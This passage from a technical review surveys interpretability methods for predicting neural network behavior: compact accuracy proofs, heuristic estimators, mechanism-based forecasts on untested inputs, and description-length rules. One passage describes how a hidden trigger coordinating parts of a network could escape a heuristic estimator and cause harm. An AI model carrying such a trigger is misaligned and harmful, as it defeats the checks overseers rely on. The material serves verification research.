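| Brute force | Nothing | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | The output splits into separate paths, and order matters little | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
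| Sub-cubic | Also, attention depends mainly on size | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | Also, a single pattern accounts for nearly all the attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention | The same, with a cheaper bound on what the pattern misses | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | The same, with a cheaper bound on the direct path too | 28.3% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

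Unexplained dimensionality is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behavior in full, assuming the structure in the description is right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 logits to look up for each of 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs only tables of the attention score for each pair of numbers, the logits from copying each number, the logits the direct path adds, and two small corrections for position. Together they have 12,800 entries, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two. This count is a usable substitute for measuring in bits how specific a description of a network's internals is, since a description that leaves fewer values to look up rules out more.

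Each network has 8,320 weights, about 2¹³, so even the more compact proofs leave roughly as many values unspecified as there are weights. The description therefore saves little storage, but it reduces the computation needed to work out what the weights imply for 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof needs about one four-millionth of the computation that brute force does.

The proofs in the last two rows give up more than half of the guarantee without noticeably reducing the number of operations. The number of operations in some of their steps grows more slowly with the size of the network, but this network is too small for that to make a noticeable difference. Gross and colleagues also couldn't find a shortcut for the table of copying effects, which every proof has to calculate in full.

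The cubic proof remains practical for longer inputs. Networks that find the largest of 20 numbers have about 10³⁶ possible inputs, and checking them all would take around 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

### Why faithful descriptions give tighter guarantees

Several of the short proofs replace the table of attention scores with one pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the attended number. In the average network, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one, but the ratio varies, and the simplification is more faithful in networks where it is higher. Gross and colleagues compared networks under the same proof strategy, so the length of the proof stayed the same. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the guarantee was about two percentage points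 higher for each increase of 100 in the ratio, and the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between networks. This makes sense because the worst-case assumption applies only to what the description leaves out, and a more faithful description leaves out less.

Across different proof strategies, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more of the description tend to give weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Unless a network is exactly as simple as its description, a more compressed description loses more information, so greater specificity reduces coverage here too.

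Some of the loss is avoidable because it comes from taking the worst case of each part of the network separately. Suppose that two parts both respond to the last number. One adds 5 to a logit when the number is even and subtracts 5 when it is odd, and the other does the reverse, so their sum is always zero. The separate worst cases add up to −10, which no input can produce. A proof can avoid this by moving the part of one contribution that depends on the shared number into the other contribution before taking the worst case. This change raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

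### How small errors grow

The main obstacle to better proofs is how leftover errors combine over several steps. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, and the remainders looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, the combined remainder changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. The scores of neighboring numbers differ by about 7, so the noise is nearly harmless.

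Finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which is the expense that a compact proof tries to avoid. The cheaper methods give an upper limit, and some of these limits are very loose:

- The tightest method that avoids the full multiplication gives 5.67. With this kind of bound on the attention scores, the guarantee for this network was 78%.
- Multiplying together the largest amount by which each matrix can stretch a vector gives about 43.
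- A method whose cost grows only in line with the number of weights gives 97. With this bound and a shortcut for the direct path, the guarantee fell to 29%.
- Multiplying a cruder measure of each matrix's size gives 2,732, which is far more than the difference in score between 0 and 63.

All these methods assume that the worst direction of one matrix lines up, at least partly, with the worst direction of the next. Noise rarely lines up like this, but proving that it doesn't requires an explanation, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, human-readable one exists. If they are right, better interpretability research wouldn't fully solve the problem, because no short description would fully explain a network's reliability.

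Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up on small language models, gives the general rule:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in this layer

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify the difference between two inputs. If K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the error after 20 layers is over 10,000, though the actual error might still be about 0.01.

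Many language models rescale the activation vector at each layer, a step called layer normalization, which limits how wide the bounds can grow. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the fact that after this step, and before a learned rescaling, no entry in a vector of length d can be larger than √(d − 1), which is about 28 for a vector of 768 numbers. This limit doesn't depend on how many layers came before. But it holds for every input, so a bound that has grown that wide gives no information about the entry's value for a particular input.

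### Estimating the typical case

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The idea comes from earlier work on heuristic arguments at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also funded the proofs project. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value.

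Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no other information, the estimator treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Given a proof for every digit, the estimator returns the true sum, 78. At each stage it treats the unknown digits as unrelated unless an argument identifies a connection between them, a rule known as the presumption of independence.

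The presumption would let an estimate of a network's accuracy treat leftover errors as partly cancelling. If 100 unrelated errors of 0.01 are each as likely to be positive as negative, their sum is typically about 0.1, while the worst case is 1. An estimate for the largest-number networks could therefore come much closer to their true accuracy than 28%, without an explanation of why the errors cancel.

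A heuristic estimate lacks the guarantee of a proof. It can be too high, and further arguments can change it in either direction. Christiano and colleagues stress that an estimator doesn't search for arguments itself, so its output is only as sophisticated as the arguments it is given. This is a serious weakness when the aim is to rule out rare failures. If a hidden trigger makes several parts of a network work together to cause harm, an estimator given no argument about the trigger will treat those parts as independent and probably underestimate the risk. A worst-case proof would cover the trigger, although its bound might be too loose to be useful.

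No general-purpose estimator exists yet either. Christiano and colleagues propose that a good one shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, since it could otherwise correct them in advance. They tried to turn this into a requirement for specific problems. For one of these, estimating the average product of several related random quantities, they proved that calculating a certain kind of accurate estimate is #P-hard, so an efficient method very probably doesn't exist. Approximate versions are feasible under some assumptions.

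### Other tasks and larger networks

Two follow-ups extended the approach to small networks with a nonlinear layer, which the largest-number networks lack. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Researchers already knew that such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, but they had described the MLP layer only by listing its output for every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in effect calculates the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. Together, the 512 neurons approximate an integral that is largest when the candidate answer is correct. The error depends on the rectangles' widths, which are determined by the weights alone, so one calculation limits the error for all inputs. The error only had to be smaller than the quantity the layer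 calculates, which is a low standard, and the limit applies to the MLP layer, not to the accuracy of the whole network.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to assess competing explanations. Their networks receive two rearrangements of five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had attributed different algorithms to such networks, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third account that incorporates parts of both. To test it, they built an idealized network that follows the account exactly and calculated, for each input, the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the next highest. They also calculated an upper limit on how far the real network's logits could be from the idealized ones. The real network must be right on any input where the margin is larger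 than that limit.

Their proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than brute force. They couldn't get a meaningful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations. A false description can make the guarantee weak but not false, because the calculation doesn't assume the description is true. For the other 55% of networks, a weaker guarantee could mean that the network works differently than described or that the calculation is too crude. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the disagreement between the two earlier teams as a reason the field needs explicit criteria for choosing between explanations, and they consider compact proofs a promising approach.

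In these studies, people had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one shared set of features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model. A major source of error was that several features often act on the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature contributed only 30% of the total at a typical neuron. A training penalty raised this to 80% but made the crosscoder's reconstructions about 20% less accurate. Depth was a problem here too. Replacing a layer's activity with the crosscoder's reconstruction preserved over 90% of the performance at stake in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

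Other researchers have proved guarantees only for small regions of input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents algorithms that find circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. The algorithms can also guarantee agreement over a continuous range of replacement activity. The second guarantee is relevant to the indirect object circuit, which looked much worse under some replacement inputs than under others.

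In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied formal verification to sparse autoencoders and similar tools for real language models, including GPT-2. They first showed that the labels these tools produce can be fragile. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap between GPT-2's 20 most active features before and after the change could fall to 0.37 on average across layers, where 1 means identical sets. Part of this instability may come from the model itself, since its predicted next token changed for 21% of such paraphrases.

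Ladner and Althoff then calculated a guaranteed limit on the autoencoder's error for all activations in a region around a given sentence. The limit was fairly small in GPT-2's early layers and grew in later ones. Searches for bad inputs also found larger errors in the later layers, so the growth wasn't only due to loose calculations. Retraining the autoencoder for one layer reduced the limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 top features could be proven to stay active.

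They could only do this one layer at a time, because current verifiers can't handle a full language model. They also drew the region around the activations that known paraphrases produce, so the activations of an untested paraphrase may lie outside it. As of September 2026, mechanism-based guarantees that cover every input exist only for tiny networks that do simple mathematical tasks. For language models, guarantees cover only single layers, and Ladner and Althoff's cover only the neighborhood of chosen sentences.

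### Which inputs a guarantee covers

The guarantee holds only for the input distribution that the researchers specify. The cubic proof's 95.3% is a lower bound on accuracy when all 16.8 million inputs are equally likely. Someone who only wants to know that accuracy could get a much tighter estimate from a few thousand random tests, with a small chance of being wrong.

The proof is more useful when the mix of inputs changes. It settles each group of inputs separately, so researchers can reweight the groups to match a different distribution over the same inputs. Even without knowing which groups the proof couldn't settle, they can bound how far the guarantee falls. If no input becomes more than ten times as common, the 4.7% of inputs that the cubic proof couldn't settle can make up at most 47% of the new distribution, so the proof still guarantees at least 53% accuracy. But if the new distribution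 concentrates on inputs that the proof couldn't settle, the guarantee can drop to zero even though the network may be right on nearly all of them. With the sub-cubic proof, this could happen if the two largest numbers were always neighbors.

These proofs guarantee nothing about inputs outside the specified set, such as a list of five numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest choosing a very broad distribution at the start, to include whatever might come up later. They could do this because their networks accept only 16.8 million inputs, each with one right answer. For a language model, researchers would also need a formal definition of success on every prompt. Otherwise, they would have to prove something narrower, such as that the model never gives a certain token more than a stated probability.

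## Experiments that predict untested behavior from internal mechanisms

Nobody can yet write such proofs for a whole language model, so researchers have to predict how one will behave on untested inputs and then test the prediction. Most predictions in interpretability are about what a network will do after someone changes its internals. A few recent studies have instead predicted behavior on new inputs. One predicted which general rule a network would follow, another whether a model's answer to a particular prompt was right, and a third that a particular pair of characters would make a model fail.

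### Which rule a network will follow

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. A network could label every training string correctly using either of two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. The training data contained only strings on which the two rules agree, such as `(())`, which is valid under both, and `))`, which is valid under neither.

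The rules give different answers for `())(()`, which has three parentheses of each kind but whose third character closes a parenthesis that was never opened. The researchers tested every network on 1,000 strings like this. A network that follows the nesting rule should reject all of them, and one that follows the counting rule should accept them all.

All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar kinds of string, but their answers to the new ones varied widely. Sixty-six accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90%, but only three rejected all of them. Eighteen one-layer networks accepted a new string if its first character was an opening parenthesis, which neither rule implies. They can't have relied on that shortcut for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut comes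 from a circuit that the network develops early in training and later learns to suppress, but only on strings like those in the training data.

To forecast the rule, the researchers examined where each head attends from the end of the string, where the network makes its decision. They call a position a violation if the string up to that point has more closing than opening parentheses. In ())(, only the third position is a violation. Nested strings have no violations, and every new test string has at least one. A head tracks violations on a string if it gives every violation at least some threshold of attention and every other position less, or the reverse. A head counts as hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. Among the familiar strings, only invalid ones can contain both.

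Networks with at least one head that was hierarchical on familiar strings were predicted to follow the nesting rule on new ones. None of the one-layer networks had such a head, and none learned the rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. But about a third of the networks that did so had no such head, so finding one is much better evidence that a network will follow the rule than failing to find one is that it won't.

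The researchers also checked how well the forecast ranks networks they had set aside. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen network that nests gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. In one version of the test they set aside 120 networks at random, and in the other they set aside all the networks with one combination of depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training).

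| Evidence for the forecast | Random networks set aside | Untried combination set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics on where heads attend | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only, without looking inside | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had already seen similar networks, the training settings predicted behavior better than attention did, partly because one-layer networks, a third of the total, never nest. For untried combinations of settings, the settings were almost useless, while the heads still gave some information. The general statistics, which nobody had designed with nesting in mind, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads. The results therefore suggest that attention on familiar strings contains information about the rule, and that hierarchical heads are one readable sign of it.

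Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct question begins with "does", the verb of the main clause. A model that learned to move the first auxiliary verb instead would begin with "doesn't". The training sentences fit both rules. The researchers looked for a head in the first three layers that gives more than 0.2 of its attention to the main clause's auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had one, and 76% of those mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. Of the models that mostly followed that rule, 85% had such a head.

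Those percentages are less impressive than they sound, because most of the 79 models followed the main-clause rule. The published figures imply that about 53 did, or 67%. The rule was followed by 76% of the models with the head and about 40% of the 20 without it. The AUROC was 0.76. The 79 models differed essentially only in their random starting points and the order of their training data, so their training settings couldn't have distinguished them.

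### What the heads do on new strings

The forecast worked even though many heads behaved differently on the new strings. Of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings, 77% remained so on the new ones. Most networks with a hierarchical head had a type that the researchers call sign-matching. A sign-matching head attends to the violations if the whole string has too many closing parentheses, and to the other positions if it doesn't. The new strings all have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so these heads should have attended to the other positions, but a quarter of them consistently attended to the violations. If both percentages apply to roughly the same heads, only about half of the sign-matching heads did what the more detailed description implies.

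The researchers then flattened the attention of every head, so that each attended equally to all earlier tokens. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but substantially changed behavior on new strings. Networks whose heads favored violations on the new strings became worse at following the nesting rule, as expected if those heads helped to apply it, while networks whose heads kept to the sign-matching pattern became better at it. Sign-matching heads therefore seem to interfere with the nesting rule, even though their presence indicates that a network will follow it. Ablating one head at a time showed the same trend more weakly.

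This reversal appears only when heads are sorted by what they do on the new strings. When Li and colleagues sorted them by their behavior on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, flattening the attention tended to reduce nesting for both kinds of head. The quarter of sign-matching heads that switch probably explains part of the difference. The ablation's effects on familiar and new strings correlated weakly across networks (ρ = 0.24), so ablation on familiar inputs, a standard way to decide whether a component matters, would have been a poor guide to what mattered on new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable elsewhere. In the question-forming models, ablating the relevant heads changed rule-following by less than a percentage point.

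The forecast relied on a loose description, that some head separates violations from other positions. The description omits which positions the head favors and whether the network depends on the result, and those details changed on new strings. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their approach to genetic studies that link inherited traits, such as red hair and tolerance of painkillers, without tracing the cause.

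To forecast behavior this way, the researchers had to know in advance which two rules were possible and which attention pattern would indicate each. They also needed hundreds of networks to measure how reliably the patterns indicated the rules. Someone studying a single large language model has neither that knowledge nor hundreds of networks, and Li and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to such a model.

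### Whether a particular answer is right

A user of one language model often wants to know something narrower, namely whether to trust the answer it has just given. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict this, mainly for the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out at least part of a mechanism:

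- pick out the name that doesn't repeat, as in the indirect object task
- decide whether a price lies between two given amounts
- name the country that a city is in
- answer multiple-choice exam questions
- obey an instruction not to reveal knowledge of the Harry Potter books

Their methods start from a simple description with one or two intermediate variables. For the indirect object task, the variable is whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence. The next step is to find where the model stores it. A variable may be spread across many neurons, so Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for a set of directions in the residual stream. It works by interchange interventions on pairs of prompts, a base and a source:

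new activation = a_base − P·a_base + P·a_source

Here P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along the chosen directions. Suppose the source prompt lists Mary and John and the right answer is Mary, so the variable is "first". The base prompt lists Tom and Anna, and the right answer is Anna. If P captures the variable, the swap should make the model answer "Tom" on the base prompt. The search adjusts P over 10,000 pairs so that as many swaps as possible have the effect the description predicts. It doesn't change the model's weights, and it uses only prompts the model answered correctly.

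Huang and colleagues then used P to judge answers to new prompts in two ways. In the first, counterfactual simulation, they ran the model on the new prompt and inserted the stored variable from that run into runs on several familiar prompts. If the model answered the new prompt with the second name and computed "second" in the usual way, it should then give the second name on the familiar prompts too. The score was the share of familiar prompts on which this happened, or a similar measure based on probabilities. A low score suggests that the model garbled the variable or reached its answer in another way.

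Value probing takes less compute. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to tell "first" from "second" using only the stored variable. On a new prompt, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the more likely value. They expected this score to be low when the variable falls between the two values or far from both.

They compared these methods with the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. They also trained probes, simple classifiers, on activations at the prompt's last token, using examples of right and wrong answers. That position is a common choice that requires no knowledge of the mechanism.

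The researchers created new inputs by changing details that shouldn't matter and keeping the changes that lowered the model's accuracy. The table shows one change for each task. Each score is again the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, and the confidence column gives the score for the best of four ways to calculate confidence.

| Task | Change | Model accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
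|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | Different currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object | Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Country of a city | Labels in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Exam questions | Extra option claiming that A is correct | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter | Reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

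Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed conditions, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller on familiar inputs. On the price task, the last-token probe scored 0.955 and simulation scored 0.907, and on exam questions simulation scored slightly below plain confidence. With a new currency symbol, the probe's score on prices fell to 0.63, while simulation's fell by only 0.05.

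Experiments on the city task tested how the methods respond to larger changes. Each prompt gave two example cities from one country, then asked about a city in another. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and the best confidence score and simulation both scored 0.93 at ranking answers. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score's ranking performance fell to 0.74, while simulation's stayed at 0.93.

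The near-perfect result on the indirect object task needs some caution, because judging whether a swap worked requires knowing which position the new prompt should have produced. Huang and colleagues allow this position to come from either the prompt or the model's answer. If researchers can read it off the prompt, they already know the right name and could just compare it with the answer. If they take it from the answer, the method could miss the error when a model computes the wrong position clearly and then acts on it.

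The test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which is unusual in practice. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the 0.86 for prices means that a detector set to flag 80% of wrong answers would also flag about 25% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers from a model that is 91% accurate, it would flag about 72 wrong ones and 228 right ones, so about three in four flags would be false alarms.

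These predictions used a variable from the algorithm and its location in the model. They didn't require a list of the heads that compute the variable or the connections between them. A description can also be too loose to help much. For the exam questions, Huang and colleagues could specify only a mechanism for the multiple-choice format, whose variable is the position of the option the model picks. They think simulation probably didn't beat confidence on familiar questions because this position says little about whether the model knows any law or algebra. With the extra option added, simulation did only slightly better than confidence.

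Variables were generally better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly when swapping them had the predicted effect more often, but this stopped being true once nearly every swap worked. Some early-layer variables controlled the output almost perfectly but were weak predictors on new inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to get the answer right.

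All of these methods read the model's internals while it processes the new prompt. They can check whether a known mechanism is working on that prompt, but they can't forecast behavior on a prompt that nobody has run. Researchers couldn't have used them to predict that Surinamese examples would lower accuracy to 72%. The study makes a smaller extrapolation. It assumes that the link between an intact variable and a right answer, which the researchers found on familiar prompts, still holds on changed ones. For these tasks it mostly did, so the methods can help judge the model's answers when nobody has an answer key.

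### Forecasting a particular failure

A forecast made before anyone runs the input is a harder test of an explanation. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) made one in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out how many characters the current line has used, estimate how many remain, and compare this with the length of the next word. In the main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word, "aluminum", would take it to 51 with its space. The model correctly gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

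The team found that several attention heads together estimate the number of characters in the current line, using the previous line break as a reference point. Early in a line, each head attends mostly to the break. Further along, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, and its output amounts to the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, with a correction for long or short words. The model represents the count as a position on a curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions of the residual stream. When the researchers replaced the activity in those dimensions with the average for a different count, the model's line breaks changed accordingly.

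The researchers then looked at the counting heads in records of changes to computer code. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to the characters @@, which mark the start of a section in these records, where a count might sensibly begin. The researchers reasoned that @@ might also draw these heads' attention away from the previous line break in ordinary prose, where it means nothing. Inserting it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, and the heads attended to both @@ and the previous break. Inserting @@ also led the model to answer incorrectly when prompted directly to compare two lengths.

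Any odd characters in the middle of a sentence might slightly disrupt a model's prediction, so the team tried 180 character pairs in the same place. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of those were also associated with code, such as >> and closing brackets. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

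This is good evidence that the mechanism is real and that knowing it can reveal a failure that ordinary testing would probably miss. But the forecast was fairly modest. It predicted the direction of the effect for one pair of characters but not its size, and the published tests of line breaking center on one prompt. The correlation across the 180 pairs came from running the model on each pair and recording the attention, so it doesn't show that the team could have identified the other harmful pairs beforehand. Wang and colleagues' forecast about prompts that repeat both names also predicted only the direction of the effect.

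The researchers' forecast came from a fairly narrow fact about what particular attention heads attend to, which they found by looking beyond the task they were studying. Knowing that the model counts characters would not have led anyone to @@, and neither would knowing the geometry of the curve, although the geometry is the most precise part of the account.

Whether this carries over to other models is less clear. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same behavior and the same kind of count in open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia. They found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it places line breaks. They also compared features that track position with automatically generated descriptions of those features and found ways the descriptions fail. A researcher who relied on these descriptions might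 not notice that a model was counting.

### The extrapolator's circle

Each of these forecasts assumes that a mechanism found in one set of cases also operates in another. Philosophers of science have argued about this assumption for decades, mostly in connection with medicine. LaFollette and Shanks (1996), in *Causal Disanalogy I*, examined the use of animals as models of human disease. A drug may work through different mechanisms in rats and in people. To know whether the differences matter, researchers seem to need tests on people, which would make the rat tests unnecessary.

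*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) defines a problem in policy research that philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. Justifying an extrapolation can take so much knowledge about the new population that the researcher could learn the effect from that population alone, which makes the extrapolation redundant. Arguing from tested to untested inputs risks the same circle, because the run that would show whether a mechanism handles a new input also produces the output.

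Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel, describes the problem of transferring causal claims between populations that almost certainly differ in relevant ways. *Models and mechanisms* adds that researchers must be able to establish a model's suitability from limited information about the target. In 2008, Steel proposed a solution called comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the full mechanism in the population that is easy to study, then compares the two populations only at a late stage through which every effect must pass.

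Khosrowi illustrates this with Steel's example of aflatoxin B1, a poison that mold produces. It causes liver cancer in several animal species, though some are much more sensitive than others. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. In animals, the poison goes through a series of chemical steps before it does harm, but researchers didn't need to trace every step in humans. If exposure changes the last step before cancer in humans as it does in animals, earlier differences between the species haven't blocked the effect, so researchers can ignore them.

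Counterfactual simulation resembles this, since Huang and colleagues check one variable on a new prompt that the answer is supposed to depend on, instead of retracing the whole computation. Their finding about early-layer variables also fits Steel's advice to compare at a late stage, because an early variable can be intact even when a later step has gone wrong.

Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method helps with most policy questions. The aflatoxin researchers were explaining cancers that had already occurred, but policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something nobody has tried yet in the new place. Suppose that free bed nets reduced malaria in one region. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Before anyone hands out nets in a second region, there are no data on what people there do with them, so researchers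 can't compare the late stage between the two regions. The experiments on networks differ in the same way. Huang and colleagues judge an answer that already exists, as in the aflatoxin case, while Li and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues predicted something that hadn't happened yet.

Khosrowi suggests that researchers can sometimes study part of a mechanism separately, for instance by testing the insecticide on mosquitoes from the second region. This is much easier with a network, because a researcher can run only the first half of the layers on a new prompt and examine the variable there. Value probing does this to avoid some of the computation needed to produce an answer. Running the whole network also takes little compute, so the circle does little harm for a single prompt that the researcher already has. The hard part there is judging whether the output is right. The circle matters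 for prompts that don't exist yet, groups of prompts too large to run, and cases where a test might not bring out the behavior that would occur in use.

The two forecasting studies avoided this circularity in different ways. Li and colleagues predicted each network's rule without first looking at how it handled new strings. They relied on the link between heads and rules holding across networks, so their predictions depended on similarity between networks instead of between inputs. That similarity was also a problem, since the head's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on untried combinations of settings.

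Anyone can check Gurnee and colleagues' condition, whether the text contains @@, without running the model. But the condition was incomplete. >> and several other pairs also disrupted the count, which the team learned only by running the model on them. A researcher who used the @@ rule to decide which documents were safe from this failure would have been wrong about some of them. Checking each input as it arrives would catch more of these cases, but it would not predict them in advance.

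## Ways to choose and combine levels of detail

Gurnee and colleagues predicted the trouble with @@ from a description at one level of detail, but they had no rule for choosing that level in advance. Philosophers, statisticians and interpretability researchers have proposed several such rules.

### The shortest total description

The minimum description length principle, from statistics, treats a description as a message. It adds the bits needed to state the description to the bits of surprise that remain for someone who has read it:

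total = bits to state the description + bits of surprise left in the observations

A more detailed description takes longer to state but leaves less surprise about the network's behavior. A further detail is worth including if it removes more bits of surprise than it adds to the description's length, so refinement can stop when the next detail no longer does.

Which level of detail is simplest depends on how one measures simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare three measures: the number of entities an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same two explanations differently.

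The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls its version of the rule surprise accounting. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates it with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves of the circuit use the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Someone with no explanation would give TRUE and FALSE even odds for each combination, so each TRUE output counts as one bit of surprise.

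| Explanation | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half has an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so the explanation in the second row leaves log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, of surprise per input. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to specify and removes almost exactly as many bits of surprise. Adding the pattern of ANDs and ORs shows that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half, so the OR of the two halves is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

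These totals count all 256 inputs, so none are left untested. If a researcher has tested only n inputs, the total for the OR explanation is 1 + 0.415n bits and the total for the complete one is still 23, so the OR explanation has the lower total until n reaches 54. A researcher with 40 tests who followed the rule strictly would choose the OR explanation and give each untested input a 75% chance of TRUE, although the wiring makes the output TRUE on all of them. With few tests, the rule favors loose descriptions even when a more predictive one is available.

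Applying the rule to the outputs alone would favor the description "always TRUE", which takes almost no bits and is right on all 256 inputs but doesn't show what the result depends on. The 23-bit explanation works only if both halves receive the same eight inputs. If a fault sent them different inputs, the circuit could output FALSE, and someone who knew the explanation would know to check for that. The 23-bit total doesn't reflect this dependence, because the researcher calculated it on inputs where the halves always agree.

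For networks that memorize facts, ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation if no other explanation has lower total surprise. This seems right as an account of what the network does, but a table gives no prediction for a fact that isn't in it.

ARC has also published a draft heuristic explanation of the largest-number network that Gross and colleagues studied. It roughly follows their cubic proof but approximates the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees. For larger networks, ARC proposed a generic explanation whose parameters are tuned during training to minimize total surprise. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on related work, the team has since moved to theory about simpler models, such as MLPs with random weights. It is developing a conjecture that whenever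 random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

Sampling requires a distribution, so even if the conjecture is true, it gives no guarantee for inputs drawn from a different distribution. The formal accuracy property that Christiano and colleagues propose for heuristic estimators has the same limit, because it requires errors to average to zero over a known distribution.

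### Detail that makes a difference

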